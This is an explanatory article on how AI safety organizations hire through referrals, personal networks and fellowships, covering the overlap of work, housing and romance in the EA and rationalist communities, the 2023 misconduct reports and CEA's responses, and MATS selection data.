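# Referral hiring and personal networks in AI safety organizations

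## What is referral hiring, and why do so many people in AI safety know each other?

Referral hiring means filling a job with someone recommended by a current employee or another trusted contact. Employers in every industry do it. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, the referrer, the candidate and the job's funder have often known one another for years. Many of them met through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Others met through the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong and has long been interested in reasoning well and in risks from AI. Some are friends, and some have been housemates or partners.

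People use the word "referral" for several different things. Whether referral hiring is a sensible way to staff a young field or a way to shut outsiders out depends a good deal on what the referral does.

### What counts as a referral

Suppose a research group of ten needs an operations manager. If one of its researchers posts the vacancy in a group chat, she is only passing on news. If she then tells a former colleague he would be good at the job and offers to read his draft application, her encouragement changes who applies, but the employer still knows only what he puts on the form. If she also tells the director that he fixed serious problems with the accounts at their last workplace, she is vouching for him, and the director has information about him that is missing for the other forty applicants. If the director offers him the job over lunch and never advertises it, the group has hired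 without a competition.

People treat these practices as one because a friend may do most of them in the same week, but they affect other applicants differently. Forwarding an advert to a chat disadvantages only the people outside it, and advertising publicly mostly fixes that. Vouching is compatible with an open hiring round, meaning a publicly advertised vacancy with a common application process, as long as the person vouched for fills in the same form and takes the same tests as everyone else. Hiring without a competition excludes all other applicants.

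Referral hiring, in the strict sense, requires someone to vouch for the candidate. *Referral Hire Presence Implications for Referrer Turnover and Job Performance* (Pieper, Trevor and colleagues, 2017) defines it as using a current employee's recommendation to identify and hire a new one. That definition is slightly too narrow for AI safety, because in a small field a recommendation from a former supervisor or a grantmaker can carry as much weight as an employee's.

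Referral hiring is also common outside AI safety. Pieper and colleagues cite estimates that referrals fill 30% to 50% of job openings. The University of Georgia's *It matters who you know*, which covers research by the economist Ian Schmutte, reports that one in two workers credits a friend or acquaintance with leading them to their current job. The two figures count different things. A worker who heard about a vacancy from a neighbour and then applied without a referral would count only towards the Georgia figure. Neither figure isolates jobs that employers filled without a competition.

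Better numbers are hard to get because most data sets contain little about exactly how a worker found a job, as the Philadelphia Fed's *How Do Job Referrals Impact the US Labor Market* explains. Lester, Rivers and Topa (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, avoided this problem by using a supplement to a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to separate referrals by family and friends from referrals by business contacts. In AI safety that distinction can be hard to make, since a business contact may also be a friend or housemate.

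The same people often connect AI safety organizations with new staff, and that needs explaining. It would not be unusual if half the staff had found their jobs through someone they knew.

### Ties, density and homophily

The usual terms for describing personal networks come from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). Close friends and long-standing collaborators have strong ties, while acquaintances have weak ones. The strength of a tie depends on how much time two people spend together, how emotionally intense their relationship is, how much they confide in each other and how much they do for each other.

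A policy researcher looking for a new job might hear about the same two openings from each of her three closest friends, who work in the same building and eat lunch together. A man she met once at a summer school, who now works in Brussels, might then mention a post that none of them had heard of. Granovetter uses a rumour to explain why acquaintances can bring such news. If you tell the rumour to your close friends and they tell theirs, many people will hear it two or three times, because close friends share friends. If it passes through acquaintances instead, it reaches more people and travels further. He concluded that removing the average weak tie would damage the spread of information more than removing the average strong one.

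His own survey of job changers in Newton, Massachusetts fits this. Of 54 people who had found their job through a personal contact, only 17% saw that contact often, while 56% saw them occasionally and 28% once a year or less. The sample is small for such a famous idea, and Watts writes in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that readers might be surprised that the 1973 paper is almost entirely qualitative, with only a handful of statistics.

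The argument is also about passing on news of jobs, and vouching for someone seems to work differently. Pieper and colleagues note that employees see the performance of anyone they refer as a reflection on themselves. They therefore choose carefully, and are likely to choose strong ties. It is easy to forward an advert to a near stranger, but few people will risk their reputation by recommending one. If that is right, a field that relied on forwarded adverts would spread its jobs fairly widely, while one that relied on vouching would keep them more among close contacts.

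In a dense network, most people's contacts also know one another. Granovetter hypothesized that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined contacts whom both of them know. If two people know forty others between them, they might have thirty in common if they are close friends, but perhaps four if they only nod to each other at conferences. A group with many strong ties therefore tends to become dense.

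In a dense network, employers hear about a job seeker before she applies. A director may, for example, have heard about her from two of her former colleagues. But those two may have talked to each other, or both may be repeating what her old supervisor told them, in which case the director mistakes one opinion for two.

Homophily is the tendency of people to know and recommend others like themselves. A doctoral student in machine learning who is asked to name five people who could run a new project will probably list people of about the same age with the same sort of degree, several of them from the student's own reading group. The student names them because they are the people he or she knows well enough to suggest, not necessarily as a favour. This is one way referral networks could help perpetuate inequality, a concern the University of Georgia raises alongside its figures.

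### Who employs people, and who pays

AI safety has several kinds of employer. The large AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Independent research organizations such as METR test what AI models can do. University groups and think tanks work on technical research and policy. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office also employ people in the field. Some organizations exist mainly to build the field, such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors.

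Most AI safety organizations are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active technical organizations or teams with 604 full-time staff, an average of nine each. An independent organization of nine people is unlikely to have an HR department. Whoever runs it also does the hiring, and the quickest way to start is to ask colleagues who they know.

Many of the nonprofits depend on grants, and few people award them. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing about hiring in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Its staff wrote in a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected to direct about $1 billion in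 AI grants that year from Good Ventures, their main funding partner. Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Besides sorting applications, they look for gaps in the field and headhunt founders to fill them. Coefficient Giving tells applicants in its post that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. Many jobs therefore depend on the opinions of a few dozen people.

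### Why the early staff came from two communities

For a long time, AI safety organizations had hardly anyone to hire outside their own networks. The oldest organization on McAleese's list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later started LessWrong, so the rationalist community and one of the field's first employers developed together. Effective altruists came to AI safety by looking for problems that are both large and neglected, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization from that movement, has encouraged people to work on it for over a decade. A commenter under McAleese's post who was around in 2015 recalls at most 30 people then doing research on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), a group small enough for everyone to know each other.

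These early employers also had few credentials to check. A hospital can look at a surgeon's licence and training record, but nobody in 2015 had a degree in AI safety. Employers had to judge for themselves whether candidates understood the arguments and whether they had mission alignment, meaning commitment to the organization's purpose. A few years of posting on LessWrong or running a local EA group offered evidence of both, and employers could check it easily because they had often read the posts or met the group. This evidence was a rough proxy that showed interest and stamina, but not much about whether someone could run a payroll or manage a research team.

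AI safety organizations still rely on personal connections in hiring, although the conditions that gave rise to the practice have passed. Zurek finds that organizations can usually fill finance and legal posts from outside the community, but often have to hire from inside it for work such as programme management, which requires context. Outside hiring is even harder for fieldbuilding, the work of drawing people into AI safety and helping them find a place in it, because in Zurek's view even a junior fieldbuilder needs a broad network in the field.

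Zurek also says that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from EA organizers. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no community and their job titles do not identify them as fieldbuilders. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the environmental and labour movements, among others, have decades of experience in fieldbuilding and tens of thousands of people who do it, so perhaps employers are not looking in the right places. Both may be right, since an employer who searches through friends will find few outsiders even if many exist.

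Money came through some of the same circles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people who have been in the community for a while as temporary grantmakers, according to a commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* who has done the job. However, Coefficient Giving's staff write in the same post that much of their success in finding founders has come from outside their immediate networks. The post is a job advertisement and so not a fully neutral source, but it counts against the idea that funders back only their friends.

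It is harder to say how much of the field came from the two communities, because most of the evidence is testimony. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* thought that the people working on existential risk from AI were probably all effective altruists, and made up only part of a community with perhaps 10,000 engaged members. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the opinion that ideas about AI alignment and the two communities played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These are insiders' impressions, and they may overstate the communities' role because people in a dense network mostly meet each other. A referral is not enough for some government posts, which require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

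### How large the field is now

The best dated estimate, made by McAleese in September 2025, is that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed every organization he could find and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of staff after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and output. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) had put the total at around 400 in January 2023.

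The guess is probably low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for technical researchers in past years were higher than in his 2022 edition, and reasoned that the present technical count might be too low by 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. That inference is shaky because, as McAleese replied, the new edition assumes each organization always had its current number of staff, which inflates the figures for early years even if he missed nobody.

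There are only extrapolations for 2026. A commenter under Coefficient Giving's post projected the growth forward to about 1,400 people, and a grantmaker there replied that this was too low because McAleese's figures undercount staff at the AI companies and miss academics. Zurek found no reliable estimate for the year but expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. Some of them will leave the field and some will do two fellowships, but that range is still hard to reconcile with a total of 1,400. In March, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her rough estimate is based on safety staffing at the AI companies, so it leaves out much of what McAleese counted.

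Even in a field of 1,100 people, someone who knows 200 colleagues knows fewer than one in five, so it can no longer be literally true that everyone in AI safety knows everyone else. There are also more ways into the field, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), updated in November, lists funded or free programmes that take applicants from outside the usual academic and company pipelines. The world still has only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, about as many people as the whole field had in 2015, but their number is growing quickly. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time.

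## How did friendship, shared housing and romance become mixed with work?

Friendship and work became mixed in AI safety mostly because people met through a shared interest and then moved to the same few cities. A student who reads about AI risk online may go to a conference, befriend people who work on it and move to where they live. Her new friends can then help her find a job and a room. In February 2023, TIME magazine described a woman who joined effective altruism in much the same way. She discovered the movement through books, podcasts and blogs while at college in India, moved to San Francisco as the pandemic eased, made friends at meetups and volunteered at conferences. She noticed that members in the Bay Area seemed to work together, live together and sleep together.

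Amber Dawn (2023), in *In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA*, gives a similar but more sympathetic account. Dawn describes networks of people in the movement's main hubs who date, befriend and live with one another, work at the same organizations and sometimes make decisions about one another's funding. There seem to be no figures on how many people in AI safety live this way. The evidence is mostly members' own accounts and interviews with journalists, and much of it concerns effective altruists in general, only some of whom work on AI.

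### Where people met

Many people first made contact online. Anyone can post an essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum or criticize one in the comments, and employers post vacancies there too. Someone who has written many careful comments about a technical problem may have a good reputation among people who have never met him, and one of them may suggest that he apply for a job. Because the writing is public, an outsider can check this kind of reputation much more easily than one formed over dinner.

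Local groups brought people together in person. TIME counted at least 371 active EA chapters in more than 40 countries, many of them presumably at universities. There is little evidence on how students got from a group to a job, but organizers probably noticed keen members and introduced them to people already in the field. One woman told TIME about an influential man whose role included picking out promising students and steering them towards highly sought-after jobs. A student who knew nobody else in the field would have depended heavily on his opinion of her.

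The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA community, organizes the EA Global conferences, which more than 6,000 people attended in 2022. Attendees spend some of their time in one-to-one meetings. A student who books eight of these in a weekend may learn of two vacancies, and the people she meets will form opinions of her. The purpose of a meeting is not always clear. One young woman wrote on the EA Forum that a man at a conference afterparty had talked about booking a meeting with a woman because he found her attractive.

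Shared offices turned such brief meetings into daily contact. Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationalist projects. Rent was about $70,000 a month, and food and drink another $35,000. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people, including guests and partygoers, had used the office by the time it closed in March 2023. Three organizations had their main office there, so someone who came in to use a desk might have lunch with several possible employers.

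Lightcone's staff admitted some people out of respect for their work on existential risk, and others because they were in good standing in the movement. One sign of good standing was a major grant from Open Philanthropy or from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in late 2022. Both funders also supported Lightcone. A grant could therefore help someone get a desk, and the contacts they made there might help them get the next grant, possibly before anyone had seen the results of the first.

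The people who ran the office came to dislike some of its effects. One member told them that it was often impossible to tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were trying to work out what the community rewarded. The office's founder regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Lightcone's later venue, Lighthaven, is a gated complex of five buildings and, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, the rationalists' de facto headquarters. It mostly hosts events, and Lightcone's staff think that charging for them has made people less sycophantic. Only 10 to 20 people are based there, while 100 or more had long-term access to the old office.

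In the Bay Area, people who worry about AI often share group houses, and some raise and homeschool their children together. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* describes Bay Area houses that run chores on points and leaderboards, and online guides to rent, conflict and recruiting housemates. Housemates learn things about each other that an interviewer usually wouldn't, such as whether someone pays their share of the bills and how they argue when tired. Some of this may end up in a reference, whether or not it is relevant to the job. There is less evidence about houses in other centres such as Oxford, where effective altruists also live and work close together.

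### The attractions and risks of living close together

The simplest reason to share a house is to save on rent. TIME describes a Victorian house in San Francisco where effective altruists, AI researchers and company founders lived together because the area was so expensive. A researcher on a small grant might not be able to live in the Bay Area otherwise. Housemates who work on related problems can also get comments on a draft the same evening, or hear that a team is about to lose its operations manager.

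People also value the companionship. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our writing & resources* lists advice on power dynamics that the charity's community liaison published in June 2022. The liaison, whose job includes helping with personal problems in the community, thinks that having friends, housemates and partners within the movement is well worth it for many members. A partner from the same community is likely to share one's values and understand why the work matters, which benefits people whose relatives may think that worrying about AI is eccentric.

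It is less clear that proximity leads to new collaborations. Toby Shorin, a technologist quoted in Asterisk, credits group houses with "a pretty key role" in building the social capital that drives San Francisco. However, a manager of Lightcone's office thought few new projects had come out of it, except between people who already had a long history together. This is one person's impression of one office, but he had hoped to find the opposite. Perhaps sharing a building mainly makes it easier for existing friends to work together.

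The main argument against mixing work with private life is that people come to depend on one circle for housing, income and friendship. Suppose a researcher rents a room from a colleague, lives on a grant that his friend recommended and spends her weekends with both of them. If she quarrels with the colleague, she may need somewhere else to live, and she may worry about what the friend will hear before her grant comes up for renewal. Even if she would lose nothing in the end, that worry could keep her quiet about a problem for a year. One commenter on the liaison's advice recommended making friends outside the movement, saving enough money to be able to quit, and learning skills that other employers want.

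People with little money have the most to fear from such a quarrel. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that most members of the dysfunctional groups it covers were in precarious positions, and that some could barely afford a place to sleep in the Bay Area. Those groups are extreme cases and poor evidence about ordinary shared houses, but they suggest that people who move in for the cheap rent can find it hard to leave because of it.

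Closeness may also affect how people think. Lightcone's founder wrote that many people in AI alignment found it hard to think clearly in the social environment of the time, and that many of them said they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the core of the community. The founder did not know whether their work had improved.

### When one person is another's manager, funder, landlord or partner

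It is harder to refuse a request from someone who decides your pay than one from a friend, and managers may not notice the difference because the relationship can feel equal to them. CEA's liaison admits to having this problem with favours. Someone with less influence may not feel free to refuse a request she regards as casual, and may agree to something more burdensome than she intended.

In a small field these positions also change. The liaison knows two people who have each hired the other. She knows another two who considered a casual relationship while working at the same organization and decided against it. They were relieved they had when the organization later made one of them the other's manager. A third pair had a friendship with some romantic elements, and years later one became the other's supervisor. The junior person worried that the past was affecting their treatment at work.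 With the liaison's help the two talked about it, and the senior one apologized. A conflict-of-interest check at the time of the friendship could not have caught this, because there was no conflict yet.

A funder has power over people it does not employ, including people who have not applied for anything. Funders commonly handle personal ties through recusal, in which the person with the tie withdraws from the decision. Recusal cannot help someone who is too embarrassed to apply. Some people in the movement have said they would not feel comfortable applying for funding to their partner's partner, a situation that arises in polyamorous relationships, in which people have more than one partner with everyone's consent. TIME found no current data on how common these relationships are among effective altruists, only a former EA data scientist's estimate of about 30%.

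Landlords and hosts have power over someone's housing. In a group house, the landlord may be a friend whose name is on the lease, so it is easy to forget that he has this power until there is a dispute. An employee can normally get away from a difficult colleague by going home, but this is harder when the colleague is also her landlord.

Romance between a senior and a junior person raises worries about favouritism, but it can also disadvantage the junior partner. The senior partner may be so careful to avoid favouritism that he holds her back. She may avoid applying for jobs near him, or his employer's rules may bar her from working there. If she does well, others may credit the relationship. Partners also have to decide what they can tell each other about work when each knows the other's colleagues. The liaison and her husband have agreed that if he has a complaint about an organization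 she works for, he contacts it as anyone else would.

Most encounters are less intimate than these but still carry some professional weight. According to the liaison, junior people often feel, correctly, that senior people are assessing them over lunch as possible hires or grantees, while others don't realize this is happening. One commenter, who had recently started working full time on an EA project, found it jarring that more than half the people at some social events were professional stakeholders. The liaison thinks formal policies should cover managers and grantmakers but would be too heavy-handed for the many smaller differences in influence. Amber Dawn is also wary of calls to "address" the overlap between social life and work.

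### The 2023 press accounts

TIME based its article on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women connected to the movement described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many asked for anonymity because so few people and organizations control the best jobs. The magazine checked the women's accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and spoke to other people involved and people the women had told soon afterwards. This makes the accounts much more reliable than rumour, although seven women's experiences cannot show how common misconduct was.

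One woman said the influential figure who steered students towards jobs had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn that she would be staying in his home and not in a hotel, and that he made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. A candidate in that position cannot easily leave, because she is in a foreign country and her host may influence whether she gets the job.

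Another case took place in the Victorian house in San Francisco, where a man and a woman jointly signed the lease and managed the rent. In late 2021 the man's former girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. The female co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. According to both women, the other residents then turned on her. The residents discussed the accusation in a shared document and tried to estimate the probability that he had done something terrible. One of them suggested a mediator who was well known in the community. The former girlfriend felt that the mediator had strongly urged her not to go to the authorities.

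The man denied both women's allegations and said that his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The mediator said that TIME's sources had misrepresented her words, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatize people. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did. The house had no formal relationship with effective altruism, and only about a third of its residents were effective altruists, so it is debatable how much the case shows about the movement. It does show how hard it is for housemates to judge an accusation against someone they live with. The residents had no procedure for it, and whatever they decided, they would still be living with at least one of the people involved.

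A second press account, in March 2023, described a woman who had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders in the rationalist community. When she asked her peers about the stories, they dismissed the allegations as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

The women who spoke to TIME partly blamed how male the movement was, how closely its members' careers were connected, and its polyamorous and rationalist subcultures. CEA's liaison questioned this, since sexual misconduct occurs throughout society. She had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much more serious allegations. These complaints can't be converted into a rate because nobody keeps a list of members. They also leave out unreported harassment, which Fran, a former CEA employee who later wrote about her own case, says many women have described to her.

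Vox's Future Perfect section also responded with *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), in which a writer who belongs to effective altruism called the stories horrifying and asked whether the movement could police itself. The bad publicity has lasted. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions continuing accusations of cult-like behaviour.

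### Investigations and reforms

The man who had hosted the job candidate was on the board of Effective Ventures UK, one of two linked charities that then housed CEA. He resigned in February 2023. The remaining board members, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that they were hiring a law firm to investigate his behaviour and CEA's response to earlier reports about him.

In January 2024 the boards of Effective Ventures reported that on multiple occasions he had expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, which upset several of them. Some could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. The boards also found that he had recused himself in at least one professional context but had not consistently acknowledged other possible conflicts of interest. They banned him from their activities for two years from the date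 of his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He accepted the restrictions and called his actions wrong and harmful.

The boards also found serious mistakes in how CEA had handled the reports. The employee in charge of the case was a friend of the man, and CEA had no formal way to pass it to someone else and no clear policy on when to inform the boards. She alerted them fully only after the TIME article. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but thought it had undermined the credibility of her investigation. She apologized, and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to hand the case to a colleague. The boards ordered CEA's team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on escalating cases, and began stricter background and reference checks on new board members. But Effective Ventures was already splitting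 up, and its decisions would not bind its projects once they had left.

The argument that followed on the EA Forum was partly about how much weight to give a reference. A colleague of the former board member wrote that he did not fit the pattern of a manipulative offender and had failed to understand other people's feelings. Another commenter objected that a man who charmed other men and harassed women would receive the same reference. A third replied that the opinion of someone who knows him reasonably well is still evidence. It is evidence, but mainly of how he treats people of similar standing. An employer who takes references only from a candidate's peers and superiors likewise learns little about how the candidate treats subordinates.

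A later case casts doubt on how much the new policies achieved. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) writes that a colleague sent a document about her to human resources, the chief executive and others in November 2024. The document described her rape, which had happened outside work, speculated about her mental health, and recounted how the colleague had asked her out twice, once at a staff retreat. At least 11 people at an organization of about 50 eventually had access to it, and nobody acted for nine months.

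Fran filed a complaint in 2025, and an outside lawyer concluded that the document amounted to harassment. CEA expected her to keep working in the same office as its author, with suggestions such as separate walking routes and mealtimes to keep them apart. She resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The author has since left, and CEA has hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. In March 2026, CEA's chief executive apologized publicly. He wrote that staff had focused on the document's complaints about a colleague and had failed to see that its contents were harmful.

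Fran doubts that another policy will help, because CEA had already updated its harassment rules after the earlier case, and the document's recipients included those responsible for acting on it. She also rejects the idea that an open, trusting culture inevitably leads to harassment, because her own team at CEA was just as open and, as far as she knows, nobody on it harassed anyone. The chief executive agreed that training alone would not be enough. Fran learned of the document only because one of its recipients told her privately and asked her not to tell HR.

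## How do AI safety organizations find the people they hire?

AI safety organizations advertise many of their vacancies, and several hundred people may apply for a single job. But hiring managers have said in interviews that they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who has worked with them. Some also ask people they know to suggest candidates before anyone applies, and many hire people from research fellowships.

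Nobody seems to have measured how many hires across the field come through each of these routes. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with employers in 2025 and 2026, and most of the interviewers had some stake in the answer.

### Why research employers want to have seen someone work

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a mentoring programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. He asked them what sort of people they needed and what stopped them from hiring more.

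Teichman traces the hiring habits of AI safety organizations to a shortage of senior researchers. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. More funding doesn't solve this quickly, since a new grant may pay for three more juniors without giving their supervisor any more time. Research groups therefore want people who need very little supervision, and they turn down promising juniors they would have to train.

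The shortage also makes hiring mistakes more damaging, because a hire who needs constant help takes up some of the senior time the group was trying to protect. So employers want the best evidence they can get about how a candidate works before they make an offer. Teichman concludes that this evidence comes from having worked with the candidate or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement. Employers learn far more from either than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

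Such an endorsement is a calibrated reference, meaning a recommendation from someone whose standards the employer knows. For example, if a director knows that a mentor has supervised 20 people and strongly recommended three, he learns a lot when she recommends a fourth. The same praise from a professor he has never met is much less informative because, as one of Teichman's interviewees complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

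Employers want researchers who can work independently because supervisors are in short supply. They could look for them by setting harder tests or giving more people a trial, but they probably rely on references because a trial takes up senior staff's time, while a reference may take one phone call.

It is also debatable whether employers should be so cautious. The career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described organizations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services replied that firms there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts. A bad hire does more harm to a research group of nine people than to a bank, but an empty post also harms the group, in ways that are easier to overlook.

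Teichman's explanation doesn't fit every employer. Some large organizations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. The leading AI companies also fill many safety jobs from inside. They usually choose engineers who already know their systems to build safety research into products without making the products worse at other things, so an outsider would be at a disadvantage even with a strong reference from a mentor.

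Teichman calls the study a synthesis of interview impressions and doesn't report how many of the 23 people agreed with each point. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, so it may have missed employers outside its network, and it held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because a fellowship that produces references from well-known mentors looks more valuable if employers rely on such references. MATS's donors include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which also fund much of the field.

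BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. But they would judge this from a strong record outside the field, which a candidate they don't know can have, as long as the candidate also cared about AI risk. BlueDot also has an interest in reporting this, since it then recommends its own free course as the first step.

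The preference for experienced people may get stronger. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, newcomers will have fewer entry-level jobs in which to earn a reference.

### Fellowships as long observation periods

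A fellowship gives employers this kind of evidence about people nobody in the field has met. It is a funded programme, usually lasting a few months, in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS's summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and paid a $15,000 stipend. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, among others, so a fellow's mentor often works for an organization she would like to join. By the end, the mentor has seen how she chooses between experiments and what she does when one fails. He can encourage his employer to hire her, or tell a friend at another organization how she compares with his previous fellows.

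Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on how often fellowships lead to jobs. Its fellows spend four months on projects that its researchers have proposed. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of the fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its safety staff started as fellows.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS is prestigious and probably places more people than most programmes. The figure also doesn't show how many alumni would have found such work without MATS. That may be a lot of them, given how selective the programme is. About 10% of alumni have co-founded organizations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Founders who need staff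 will probably think early of people from their own cohort.

MATS alumni don't credit contacts alone for how the programme helped them. In a 2025 MATS survey that got 123 responses, 32 people named better research or technical skills and 30 a stronger résumé, compared with 24 who named professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The people who answered were probably more successful than average, and these benefits are hard to separate. For example, a line on a résumé may impress an employer mainly because she knows the mentor.

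Employers disagree about how long they need to watch someone work before hiring them. Some told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

### Who gets into a fellowship

Fellowships move the competition for jobs to an earlier stage. Zurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, even though so many people are finishing them in 2026. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have little time for each, and Zurek thinks many promising people are rejected more or less by chance. Many fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for.

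MATS is a little less selective than that. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. An AI model first removed the clearly unsuitable applications. AI-graded scores then decided most of the places in the final stage. That left 804 people for the mentors to consider, and the mentors ranked 189 of them.

MATS applicants with contacts in the field did better in this process. Each applicant could name up to two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, but only 7.2% of everyone else.

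Much of this apparently large advantage may not come from the reference. The comparison group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom were out of the process before completing a full application. People with a referee in the field have usually worked in it too, and may be better prepared. Having a referee in the field also only weakly predicts whom the mentors will choose. If you had to guess which of two finalists in the largest track, which had 791, a mentor had ranked, knowing only whether each had a referee at an AI safety organization, you would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

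Taking part in many AI safety activities helped even less. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counts how many kinds of activity, such as courses and research programmes, each applicant ticked on the form. Among the same finalists, a guess based on that count would be correct about 52% of the time. A student who takes many courses to look committed may therefore gain very little, at least with MATS's mentors.

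Neel Nanda, a researcher and mentor, had already trained 23 of the applicants, 14 of whom scored too low to reach the final stage in the normal way. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors still ranked eight of those 14, almost the same proportion as among the nine who had passed (five). Nanda runs a separate selection process, and the eight may have come through it. The numbers are very small and don't show whether the mentors or the scores were right, but they fit Teichman's claim that employers trust what they have seen over what is on paper.

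MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides a little evidence on this from an earlier cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization got slightly better marks from their mentors than the other 54, averaging 7.65 against 7.31. Knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores. All of these fellows had been admitted to the programme, so the comparison can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

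Some people go through more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, counts 13 links between the research programmes MATS and SPAR, and 13 between the governance fellowships at GovAI and ERA. A mentor from the first programme can become a referee for the second, so getting into one programme may make it easier to get into another.

### Why generalists depend more on contacts

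Aspiring researchers can at least see the steps ahead of them: read the main papers, take a course, apply for a fellowship and use their fellowship mentor's reference to apply for jobs. Most fail at one of these steps, but they know what to try next.

Topaz (2026) argues in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* that generalists, the people who work in operations, organization-building or research management, have few places to prove themselves. Organizations won't give an untested junior an important operations job, and there are few other ways to test one, so employers match people to jobs through ad hoc referrals and personal networks. Zurek also thinks personal connections are a generalist's most promising way in, because the fellowships mostly select for research skills.

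In 2026, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety studied how organizations in the field find the people they hire. They approached about 20 organizations and heard back from 12. By the time they published, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. Most of the participants ran operations, finance or hiring at organizations that work on governance or fieldbuilding.

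Four participants said that personal connections were their most common way of hiring generalists, and all but one of the others implied it. A director might approach someone she already knew, take a departing employee's recommendation, or hire someone she had met at a conference. Several organizations had tried open hiring rounds, but these often drew few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough.

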